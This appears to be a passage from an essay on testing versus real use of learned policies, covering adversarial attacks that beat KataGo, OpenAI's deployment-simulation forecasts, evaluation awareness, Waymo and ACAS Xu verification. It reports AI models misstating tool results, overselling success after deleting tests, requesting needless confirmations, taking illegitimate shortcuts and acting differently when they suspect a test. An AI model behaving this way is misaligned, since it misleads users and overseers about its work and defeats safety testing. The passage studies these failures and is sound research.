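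Reading KataGo's look-ahead would not necessarily reveal the fault either. Most branches stop before the end of the game and rely on the network's estimate of the chance of winning, which was wrong in cyclic positions. A reviewer would have seen many continuations with an estimated 99 percent chance of winning and no explanation of the estimates. The look-ahead is not a plan of the kind Drexler proposed, although players find KataGo's analysis useful for studying their games.

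More look-ahead made KataGo harder to beat, as the table shows, and unlimited look-ahead would remove every mistake. But in the games the adversary won when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, the decisive move came earlier relative to the capture than in games with less look-ahead. The adversary had probably learned to prefer traps that took more moves to play out.

### Why 57 million games were not enough

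Even if each game lasted 300 moves, KataGo's training games would contain only about 17 billion positions, while Go has roughly 10¹⁷². Almost every position in the middle of a real game is therefore new to KataGo, yet it usually plays such positions better than any human. This is further evidence against the strong view, so the cyclic positions need a more specific explanation.

In a comment on the explainer *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* (2023), KataGo's creator, David Wu, estimated that large rings of stones that are not already safe probably occur in fewer than 0.1 percent of games. That could still mean tens of thousands of training games, but they were too small a share for training to gain much from handling the rings correctly.

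Wu also suggested that the network had instead learned to count a group's liberties by adding them up from stone to stone along the chain. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which information travels mainly between neighboring points, one layer at a time. Counting this way works for a line or a branching shape, but on a ring the count can go around and include the same liberties again, making the group look safer than it is. When Wu edited positions to break the ring but left the inner stones surrounded, the error disappeared. Wu was more than 70 percent confident in the general picture.

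Self-play probably hid the problem further, because both players had the same weakness and would rarely exploit it. Comparing KataGo with similar programs might not have revealed it either, because they shared the weakness, like the program versions that Knight and Leveson tested. Without any training against them, the adversary won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, both of which top professionals almost never beat.

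If rings occur in 0.1 percent of test games but an attacker creates one in every game, C in the earlier bound on failure rates is 1,000. A program that fails in 0.1 percent of test games could then lose every game against that attacker.

### Defenses against the attack

After an early version of the paper appeared in 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks, and it won 47 percent of 400 games in which KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

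Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses more thoroughly by training new adversaries against each. In the results below, the defended program examined 65,536 positions per move.

| Defense | What changed | Games lost to a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo's own training, as of May 2024 | A few tenths of a percent of self-play games started from chosen positions, mostly cyclic ones | 56% |
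| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 18% of the defender's training games were against the latest adversary | 42% |
| Vision transformer | A network design that can relate distant parts of the board directly | 78% |

The 56 percent result is the most informative because KataGo's developers had already added positions from two of Tseng and colleagues' earlier attacks. The new adversary used a larger, more oblong ring. A human can easily handle the variations once someone has explained the idea, but the networks did not generalize well from one to another.

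One of those earlier attacks worked without a ring, by leading KataGo's December 2023 network to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating positions stops it from recapturing. KataGo lost 91 percent of games this way when it searched 512 positions per move, though searching more positions made the attack less effective.

The transformer result weakens the part of Wu's explanation that involves convolution. Tseng and colleagues trained the transformer only on its own games, and it won two of three games against professionals. It still misjudged rings, which suggests that self-play may be the more important cause, although a much larger transformer might do better.

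Defense may still be possible. Protecting each network against a fixed attack took little computing, and new attacks on the defended networks generally took more computing than attacks on undefended ones. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them.

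### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju et al., 2025) reported a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 of the original adversary's games, the network reduced the probability of a successful attack from 70.44 to 23.91 percent. That is a real improvement, but because the games were recorded, the adversary could not adapt to the new defense, as earlier adversaries had done to recover.

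KataGo has kept training, and by July 2026 its public training run had collected 95.3 million games. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu said that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because rings can combine with other features of a fight in too many ways for hand-picked examples to cover. The KataGo project has also released a transformer network, which the game-analysis service AI Sensei, in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, describes as significantly stronger. The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their results don't show whether a new adversary would beat the transformer network.

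In ordinary play, the best humans still need a head start. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one after receiving a two-stone handicap, as the Chinese news site Guancha reported in *Given Two Stones, the World's Top-Ranked Korean Player Beats AI* (2026). He won by avoiding fights and securing territory. Pelrine, a much weaker player, had won even after giving his opponent a nine-stone handicap.

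### What a failed search is worth

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a probability q that a policy has a serious weakness, and that a search would find such a weakness with probability d. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the weakness exists becomes

q × (1 − d) / (1 − q × d)

If the odds start even, a failed search with d = 0.9 reduces the probability to 9 percent. With d = 0.1, the probability falls only to 47 percent, so the reviewer learns almost nothing. Only a proof that covers every state in a defined set makes d equal to 1.

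The Go experiments show how easily a reviewer could overestimate d. Wang and colleagues also tried simple scripted opponents, which played along the edge, in a spiral, at random, or by mirroring KataGo's moves. None worked well against KataGo with the passing rule, and a tester who tried only these would have declared it robust. The cyclic adversary won only on boards of at least 12 by 12, so a search limited to the popular 9-by-9 board would probably have missed the attack.

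Even a strong search method can miss failures because of where it started. Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary against the final network from the nine rounds, this time from an earlier starting point. It won 81 percent of games when the network examined 512 positions per move, but only 4 percent at 4,096, and further training did not help. The adversary from the ninth round won 42 percent of games against the same network with 16 times as much look-ahead, so a reviewer who saw only the 4 percent result would have been wrong to conclude that moderate look-ahead made the network nearly safe. The ninth-round adversary also beat the networks from three earlier rounds, which had looked robust because the new adversaries trained in those rounds did relatively poorly.

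Go also makes searching unusually easy, because the rules define a loss. To search for the delivery robot's failures, somebody would first have to write a score that counts a blocked exit as a failure, as they would for minimax regret training. Reviewers can at least measure d roughly by running the same search on policies with known weaknesses. The 2022 KataGo network would be a good first test for a new method of attacking Go programs. If the method can't rediscover the ring there, its failure to beat a newer network is little reassurance.

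## What deployed systems show about the gap between tests and use

A Go position fits on a grid of 361 points, but a language model's state is its whole context: the developer's instructions, every earlier message, and any file, web page or error message that a tool has returned. Changing even one character produces a different state.

A language model in use is almost always in a state that did not occur in its training or testing. If a conversation has 100 places where either of two wordings would be equally natural, it has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A few very short states, such as a bare "hello", recur often, but practically every long conversation or agent task is new to the model.

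To predict how such a model will reply in one new conversation, a reviewer has to assume that it will treat that conversation like others in the record. To predict only how often it misbehaves, the reviewer can make a weaker assumption, that next month's conversations will resemble last month's as a group. If the strong view were right, there would be no reason to expect either kind of forecast to work. Developers can check this by making a forecast before they release a model and counting the failures afterwards.

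### Replaying real conversations with an unreleased model

OpenAI makes such forecasts with a method called deployment simulation, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). It has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with a model already in use.
2. Keep each conversation up to that message, which gives a "prefix", and delete everything after it.
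3. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
4. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehavior, and count how often each known kind occurs.
5. After the release, count the same things in real conversations and compare.

Williams and colleagues studied four releases, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of behavior. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine involved misleading the user, such as by claiming to have finished work that the model had not done. Another model graded simulated and real replies in the same way, so a consistent grading error would distort both rates but affect the comparison less.

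The easiest thing to forecast is whether a behavior will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation's forecasts with those from Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test made of real prompts that had previously caused misbehavior. That test covers only nine kinds of harmful content, which gives 27 cases over three releases. In 13 of these, the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92 percent) and Challenging Prompts in seven (54 percent). Across all 27 cases, the simulation was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

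The challenging prompts missed six large changes, three of which involved extremist content. The models never produced any in response to those prompts, so the test recorded no change each time, while the rate in use rose, fell and rose again. Prompts chosen because older models failed on them can easily miss the situations where a new model fails.

### Comparison with last time's figures

Across 60 forecasts of exact rates (20 categories for each of three models), the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5.

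The correlation is less impressive than it looks. Some of these behaviors are more than 100 times as common as others, and the common ones tend to stay common from one model to the next, so any forecast that keeps roughly the right order will score well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the simulation's correlation is about 0.88, calculated from the published rates, while copying the rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2, would have given about 0.87.

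Williams and colleagues had registered in advance the hypothesis that the simulation would beat this copying method. They scored each forecast with

loss = −[K × ln(p) + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N

where p is the forecast rate and K is the number of bad replies among N real ones. A lower loss means that the actual count was less surprising given the forecast. The simulation had the lower loss for 11 of the 20 categories but a slightly higher loss on average. The statistical test gave p = 0.66, so the hypothesis had no support.

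A few of the figures, in cases per 100,000 replies, show why:

| Behavior | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

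In the first row, the simulation correctly predicted that the rate would triple, which nobody could have predicted from GPT-5.2's record. In the fourth row, the simulation predicted a large fall, but the rate rose. Without that category, the simulation would have had the better average, so 20 categories are too few to settle which method is better overall.

The simulation did better on large changes, where a forecast is most needed. Among behaviors whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, its forecast was closer to the new rate than the old rate was in 8 of 11 cases. Among behaviors that changed less, it was closer in 3 of 9. A reviewer would have trouble using this difference, because nobody knows before the release which behaviors belong to which group.

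Williams and colleagues disclose that they improved the simulation after GPT-5.4 came out and then froze new forecasts, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. They also report finding that someone had copied GPT-5.2's rate in the fourth row as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the simulation look better.

Even with these reservations, the results are hard to reconcile with the strong view. GPT-5.4's replies in conversations people had held with GPT-5.2 were evidence of how it replied in other people's conversations some weeks later, even though almost none of the later states could have been identical to the earlier ones.

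### What went wrong with calculator hacking

The largest error is in the last row of the table, for a behavior that OpenAI calls "calculator hacking" and that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The problem more than tripled, while a reviewer who relied on the forecast would have expected it almost to disappear.

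There are two possible explanations for an error like this. People may have had different conversations with GPT-5.4 than with GPT-5.2, or the replay may have failed to reproduce the conditions of real use. To separate them, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own conversations. The overall error is then the product of two ratios:

forecast / use = (own-prefix replay / use) × (forecast / own-prefix replay)

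The first ratio uses the right conversations, so any difference comes from the test environment. Both sides of the second ratio use the same environment, so any difference there comes from the older prefixes.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfectly faithful, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the replay generated replies with different software from the live product, a problem they have since fixed. The replay preserved every word of the conversation but changed something else that affected the model's behavior.

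This is fairly good news for predicting behavior in new states. A replayed conversation contains the old model's earlier replies, whereas in use the new model continues from its own. Small differences could have built up, as they do when a robot copies a human driver, but here they mattered less than the engineering. However, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are closely related models in the same product, and Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about a large jump in capability.

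They also found that the rate of a typical behavior varied more from week to week under one model than it changed between that model and the next, which makes any single rate look less reliable. OpenAI was adjusting the models' standing instructions during those weeks, so some of this variation may reflect changes to the system rather than to its users. They suggest using only the most recent conversations for future forecasts.

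### Agents and their tools

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each result depends on files and services that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model live access could cause the damage the test is supposed to predict.

Williams and colleagues worked with about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff and had a second language model simulate the tool results. They gave the simulator the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results, and read-only access to network services. GPT-5.4 then saw a real continuation and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It mistook the simulation for the real one only 11.6 percent of the time when the simulator lacked these resources, but 49.5 percent of the time, about what guessing would give, when the simulator had all of them. A stronger model might notice differences that GPT-5.4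 missed.

Task length also matters. In an account of its safeguards for long-running models, OpenAI says it paused internal use of a new model after a series of incidents, and concludes that tests should match real use in both the length and the mix of tasks. It turned the incidents into new tests and found that improvements on those tests led to safer behavior in use. So for agents too, behavior in tests can predict behavior in use, at least when the tests are based on past failures.

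### Rare and new states

A replay can find only what happens in the conversations it replays. OpenAI puts the practical limit at about one case in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

The registered check for new kinds of misbehavior in real use had a higher threshold, about 0.003 percent, based on the assumption that the search would notice any new behavior that appeared at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. A behavior with a true rate of 0.003 percent would appear about 20 times on average in a sample of that size, and fewer than ten times in only about one sample in 200. The search found no new behavior in GPT-5.4, but a behavior just under the threshold could still occur more than 28,000 times in a billion replies.

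Other states were missing for reasons unrelated to rarity. The ChatGPT study left out business customers, outside software that calls the models directly, coding agents, temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, and everyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. In the earlier bound on failure rates, any use that occurs only in those settings belongs to U, the share that testing never reaches. Old conversations also cannot contain a tool that OpenAI has not yet released, or the requests people will make once they learn what a new model can do. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) makes the general point that testing software agents can narrow the gap between a test environment and an open, changing world but can never certify that the gap has closed.

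OpenAI accepts these limits and recommends using the simulation in addition to adversarial testing and targeted work on rare, severe failures. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists the simulation alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial auditing.

### Forecasts from old public conversations

Outside reviewers cannot replay OpenAI's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried using WildChat instead, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3 percent consisted of a single greeting.

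Forecasts based on these old conversations were, on average, within a factor of about three of the real rates for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking in these conversations about as often as it did in use, although the people who wrote them had been talking to much earlier models. A failure can therefore show up even when nobody chose the contexts to look for it.

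Forecast errors were about 37 times as large for the six behaviors most closely connected with agents as for the other behaviors. These six include misreporting tool results and claiming to work in the background. The moderate view would lead us to expect this, since short chats resemble other chats but have little in common with a long task full of tool calls.

Failure rates can differ widely even between two collections of real agent work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from the nonprofit research lab Transluce, examined 8,600 real coding sessions. In the public SWE-chat collection, agents severely oversold their success in 1.8 percent of sessions, for example by reporting that they had converted a set of tests after deleting one they could not convert. In Transluce's own sessions, the figure was 0.1 percent. The users, tasks and models all differed, so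 it is unclear which explains the gap. A company that estimated its failure rate from one collection but used agents as people did in the other could be wrong by a factor of 18.

### Can models tell that they are in a test?

Replays have another advantage over invented tests, which is that a model may be less likely to recognize them as tests. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, may or may not change what the model does. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) explains that a model's internal activity may distinguish tests from use while its answers stay the same, and that its answers may shift because of superficial formatting without any lasting internal representation of "this is a test".

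Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read transcripts of its own work and judge which came from tests. In every group of ordinary tests, it labeled at least 98.9 percent of transcripts correctly, mostly from obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It also labeled 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of replays as tests. The real conversations it mislabeled were often ones where a user was informally trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. The two rates are close partly because a replay differs from a real conversation only in its last reply. This similarity also makes replays attractive as a testing method, because the model is responding to something a real person wrote.

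Recognizing a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. Across 15 tests for scheming, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated for alignment in 26.8 percent of runs, compared with 0.018 percent of real conversations. Most of the mentions during testing came from a single test about sabotaging a safety evaluation, and the rate was 4 percent or lower in 13 of the 15 tests.

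So ordinary tests contain the kind of signal that Santos-Grueiro's evaluation-aware policies depend on, and replays remove most of it. Other developers have begun to make the same comparison. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose outputs mentioned being tested about as often in most of its safety evaluations as in real use. The exception was a test that tried to trick the model into breaking its rules, where the developers expected its outputs to mention the trick.

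### Models that did worse in tests than in use

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied long agent tasks in which the agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six models had lower success rates in tests than in comparable real decisions. This is the opposite of the usual worry, which is that a model will behave well in tests and badly afterwards.

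Part of this gap may exist because the tests were harder, since the decisions compared were similar but not identical. So Hsu and Arnesen also changed what the agents read. Telling them they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them what the test was for produced a large increase if the stated purpose was correct and a large decrease if it was wrong. The models with the largest gaps between tests and use also most often wrote down a wrong guess about the purpose.

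Suppose an agent has to repair a program and finds a note telling it not to touch a certain folder. It may work around the note if it takes the task for a test of programming skill, but it will stop if it takes the task for a test of whether it respects restrictions. In real use, it may not infer anything about what is being measured.

*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports similar evidence from a smaller open model, Qwen3-32B, based on cases where its written reasoning raised the possibility of a test. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described the user as testing its abilities than when it described the user as testing its limits.

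*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a result from the same month that seems to conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was put in an environment with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut, and it took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs. With one line added at the start of the prompt, the figure fell to 7 percent. The same line had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 percent.

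The added line was "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." This revealed that the model was in a test and strongly hinted at what the test measured. Hsu and Arnesen found that information about what a test measures matters, so the two results may well be compatible. Checking this would require running Fable 5.2 with a line that reveals only that it is in a test.

The author calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days, and the 34 and 7 percent figures come from a single environment. Fable 5.2's shortcut rate averaged around 10 percent across the author's wider set of such traps, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. But when an ordinary programming task happened to have exploitable flaws, Fable 5.2 exploited them. A reviewer who had seen only the traps might have underestimated its tendency to take shortcuts.

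Earlier evidence mostly fits the familiar worry that models behave more safely when they suspect a test. In a late 2025 talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn reported that suppressing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behavior and that inducing it reduced such behavior. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which language models control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was given hazardous tasks. It acted unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes in which its reasoning showed suspicion of a test and in 39 percent of the others. This is only a correlation, and the tasks that looked most like tests may also have had the most obvious hazards. In one episode, though, a model reasoned that it was probably in a simulated test and that the right answer might be to refuse, then guessed that the test "probably wants the pour done" and poured.

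These findings show that awareness of being tested can make a model look better or worse, depending on the model and on what it takes the test to be about. A reviewer therefore can't just treat test results as a best case and add a margin. The effect has to be measured for each model and each kind of test, and developers don't always publish enough to do that. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes this complaint about Anthropic's own report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of that model's audit transcripts, readings of its internal activity suggested that treating the situation as a test had influenced a substantive choice, but the report gives little or no indication of whether this made the choices better or worse.

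Outsiders are only beginning to examine such questions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, starting in December 2026, of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviors such as deception. Transluce will write the report, but OpenAI can ask for redactions.

### Waymo's record and the freeway closures

A record of actual use avoids the problem of unrealistic tests. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, a November 2026 report in Fortune, gives the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. According to that analysis, the cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The distance is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a safety demonstration would need if no one died.

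On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways. According to the same report, several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, while its cars kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

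Both parts of this record can be accurate, because the 82 percent figure is an average over all the miles and is based only on injuries. A car that enters a closure without hurting anyone adds nothing to the injury count. A regulator who wants to know what the cars do at closures needs a record of closures, much as the hospital needed a record of alarms.

By keeping the cars off freeways, California removed a whole class of situations from use without having to predict what the cars would do next time. The hospital could do the same by cutting the robot's power whenever the alarm sounds. The cars still drive on city streets, and their record there remains relevant to that driving.

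Waymo is an imperfect test of the argument because its software is not one learned policy. It combines several learned models with detailed maps and separate checks on the car's planned path, and remote staff can advise a car that is stuck. The company has also changed the software many times over those 270 million miles. The good average therefore reflects the whole system, including the remote staff. The fault at the closure could lie in a network that failed to recognize the barriers, an outdated map, or a written rule that did not cover the case. If a network missed the barriers, a rule against entering closed roads would not have helped, because the car would not have applied it.

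## What exhaustive analysis found when a collision-avoidance table became a network

Waymo's record can't show how a learned policy compares with a written plan, because its cars use both at once. A more direct comparison is possible with ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that determines when an unmanned aircraft should turn away from another aircraft. Its designers stored its decisions in a table with an entry for every state on a grid, and researchers later trained neural networks to reproduce the table in a fraction of the memory. These networks are small enough for a computer to work out what they do across whole ranges of untested states.

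### One set of decisions in two forms

ACAS Xu has seven inputs:

1. the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder
2. the direction of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading
3. the intruder's heading, also relative to the aircraft's own
4. the aircraft's own speed
5. the intruder's speed
6. the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation
7. the previous advisory

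The system can issue five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means that no turn is needed, and the other four call for a weak turn (1.5 degrees a second) or a strong turn (3 degrees a second) to the left or right. For every state on the grid, the table holds a score for each advisory, and the system issues the one with the best score. Sensor readings rarely fall on a grid point, so the system uses the nearest one.

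*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes five such tables, one for each previous advisory, which together form an explicit plan. Each table covers 10 × 41 × 39 × 39 × 12 × 12 = 89,799,840 states.

An earlier version of the table took up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for certified aircraft hardware. *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues, 2016) proposed replacing it with a neural network. One large network took 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory, so *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) divided the work among 45 small ones, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values for the time until vertical separation is lost. Together they need less than 3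 megabytes. In the set that other researchers later studied, each network has six hidden layers of 50 units and about 13,000 parameters.

Julian and colleagues simulated 10 million encounters with noisy sensors. Near mid-air collisions occurred in 1.45 of every 10,000 encounters with the networks and 1.47 with the table, so on average the networks were about as safe as the table. But simulations evaluate only a finite number of encounters and can't guarantee that a network will perform correctly in the others, as *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) points out.

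### Proving what a network does throughout a region

Formal verification checks mathematically that a property holds for every input in a defined set. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) applied it to the ACAS Xu networks. One of their properties is that the system must order a turn if an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. They defined this as an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead and within about 2.4 degrees of flying directly towards the aircraft. The aircraft's own speed must be at least 980 feet per second and the intruder's at least 960. "Clear of conflict" must not have the best score in any of these states.

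Their program, Reluplex, tries to find an exception:

1. It assumes the opposite of the property, that "clear of conflict" does have the best score somewhere within those limits.
2. It writes the network as a set of constraints. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum, which gives a linear equation. The unit then outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise.
3. It searches for numbers that satisfy all the constraints together. It starts with numbers that break some of them and repairs these one at a time.
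4. If the same unit keeps needing repair, the program splits the problem into two cases, one in which the unit's sum is at least 0 and one in which it is at most 0. Within each case, the unit follows a simple linear rule.
5. If the program finds numbers that satisfy every constraint, they describe a state in which the network breaks the property. If every case ends in a contradiction, no such state exists, and the property is proved.

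Katz and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that has one input, x, and two hidden units, which receive x and −x. The network's output is the sum of the two units' outputs. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, and a reviewer wants to know whether the network's output can ever reach 1.5. The unit that receives x outputs a value between 0 and 1. The unit that receives −x never gets a positive input, so it outputs 0. The sum therefore can't exceed 1 for any x in the range, and the reviewer can rule out 1.5 without running the network.

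An ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden units, so splitting on all of them would produce 2³⁰⁰ cases. In practice, Katz and colleagues often needed to split on only about a tenth of the units, because the limits on the rest then left one possibility for each. Checking the straight-ahead property on 42 networks took 52,080 splits and a little under eight hours.

| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
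| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved on all |
| Intruder straight ahead, moving away but slower: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved on all |
| Distant, slow intruder: score for "clear of conflict" stays within a set limit | 45 | Proved on 41, out of time on 4 |
| Distant, slow intruder: "clear of conflict" is never the worst choice | 36 | Proved on 1, counterexamples on 35 |
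| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Out of time |
| Large vertical separation after a weak left: "clear of conflict" or weak left | 1 | Counterexample |

They also proved four more properties, each on a single network.

The last row of the table shows a real fault, a state in which the network disagreed with the collision-avoidance table it was supposed to copy. The team planned to retrain the network. The 35 counterexamples arose because the networks strongly favor repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The researchers decided that this was acceptable, which means they had specified a property they didn't need.

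A proof can also cover less than its description suggests. The straight-ahead property covers only about one part in 40 million of a network's input range. In those states, the two aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at roughly 1,940 feet per second or more. If they were at the same altitude, they would meet in less than a second, far too soon for a turn of 3 degrees a second to help. So the proof shows that the networks output a turn advisory in these states, but not that the turn prevents a collision. The rule against strong turns at large vertical separations covers one network's entire input range, but Reluplex could not prove or disprove it.

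Verification tools have become much faster. The original ACAS Xu checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), the tools had 116 seconds for each of 186 such checks. Rounding errors are still a problem. Katz and colleagues used ordinary computer arithmetic and warned that their program does not strictly guarantee a correct result. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the organizers tightened their rules this year because the old rounding tolerance could have let both a proof of a property and a counterexample to it count as correct.

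### Searching backward from a collision

Each Reluplex property concerns one advisory. But whether two aircraft avoid each other depends on a sequence of advisories lasting a minute or more, and each turn changes the state in which the system issues the next one. Bak and Tran (2022) analyzed the whole sequence in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*.

They made assumptions that favored the system. The sensors are perfect, the aircraft obeys every advisory immediately, and the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed. If the networks can't prevent a collision under these conditions, they can't guarantee safety under worse ones. The search works like this:

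1. Take every possible near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart with no vertical separation, and divide them into small groups by position, speed, heading and last advisory. The first attempt had 1,267,200 groups.
2. For each group, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Round those earlier states to a grid, run the networks on them, and keep only the states in which a network would have issued the advisory that leads to the collision.
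4. Repeat, one second at a time. If no earlier states remain, the system can't reach that group of collisions. If the search gets back to a point where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range, it has found a complete path from a normal start to a collision.
5. Replay that path without the rounding. If the aircraft no longer collide, use a finer grid and search again.

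This usually found a real collision in less than a minute. In one encounter, the aircraft was flying at 114 feet per second (78 miles per hour) and had already cleared the path of an intruder coming up from behind at 1,100 feet per second. The networks' commands then turned it right repeatedly, back into the intruder's path. If the aircraft had kept its course, there would have been no collision.

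An intruder at 750 miles per hour is an extreme case, though within the speeds the networks are meant to handle. In another collision, the intruder flew at a more ordinary 390 feet per second, or 266 miles per hour. Shortly before that collision, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right just as the intruder passed directly behind the aircraft. The number that encodes the intruder's direction jumps there from −180 to 180 degrees, although the intruder has barely moved. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause. As with the delivery robot's alarm sensor, how an engineer chose to encode an input may have determined what the policy did.

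Bak and Tran compared their method with random simulation, using the same favorable assumptions. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters each with both aircraft at the same altitude, and another 100 with the aircraft losing vertical separation. The same-altitude batches averaged 17 collisions each. The others averaged 0.07, so most of those contained none. Even 150 million random encounters of each kind missed large parts of the unsafe range.

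| Unsafe encounters | Most extreme in random simulation | Found by backward search |
|---|---|---|
| Slowest intruder, same altitude | 927.6 ft/s | 390.1 ft/s |
| Fastest own aircraft, same altitude | 452.3 ft/s | 881.6 ft/s |
| Fastest own aircraft, changing vertical separation | 343.0 ft/s | 964.1 ft/s |

A reviewer who had only the simulations might have concluded that the aircraft was safe at speeds above 500 feet per second.

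Unlike the adversaries that beat KataGo, the backward search can also prove that there are no failures to find. When Bak and Tran required the aircraft to fly at 1,000 feet per second or more, the search examined 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes and ruled out every collision. The proof offers limited reassurance because few unmanned aircraft can fly that fast (about 680 miles per hour), and it applies only to a version of the system that rounds its inputs to the grid before running the networks.

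That limitation may be useful, however. A network that receives only rounded inputs has a finite number of states, so it behaves like a very large table, whatever its internal design. Engineers could keep the rounding in flight so that the proof would apply to the system in use, though the system would perform slightly worse.

These results don't show that compression caused the collisions, because Bak and Tran searched only the networks, and the original table might fail in some of the same encounters. In one of their examples, the networks output a turn command as soon as the intruder came into range, but the aircraft was too slow to get out of the way, so even a perfect copy of the table would probably not have prevented the collision.

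### How closely the networks match the table

Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 networks with their tables, state by state. The networks agreed with the tables in 92 to 99 percent of states where the table entry was "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70 percent of states where the entry was a turn.

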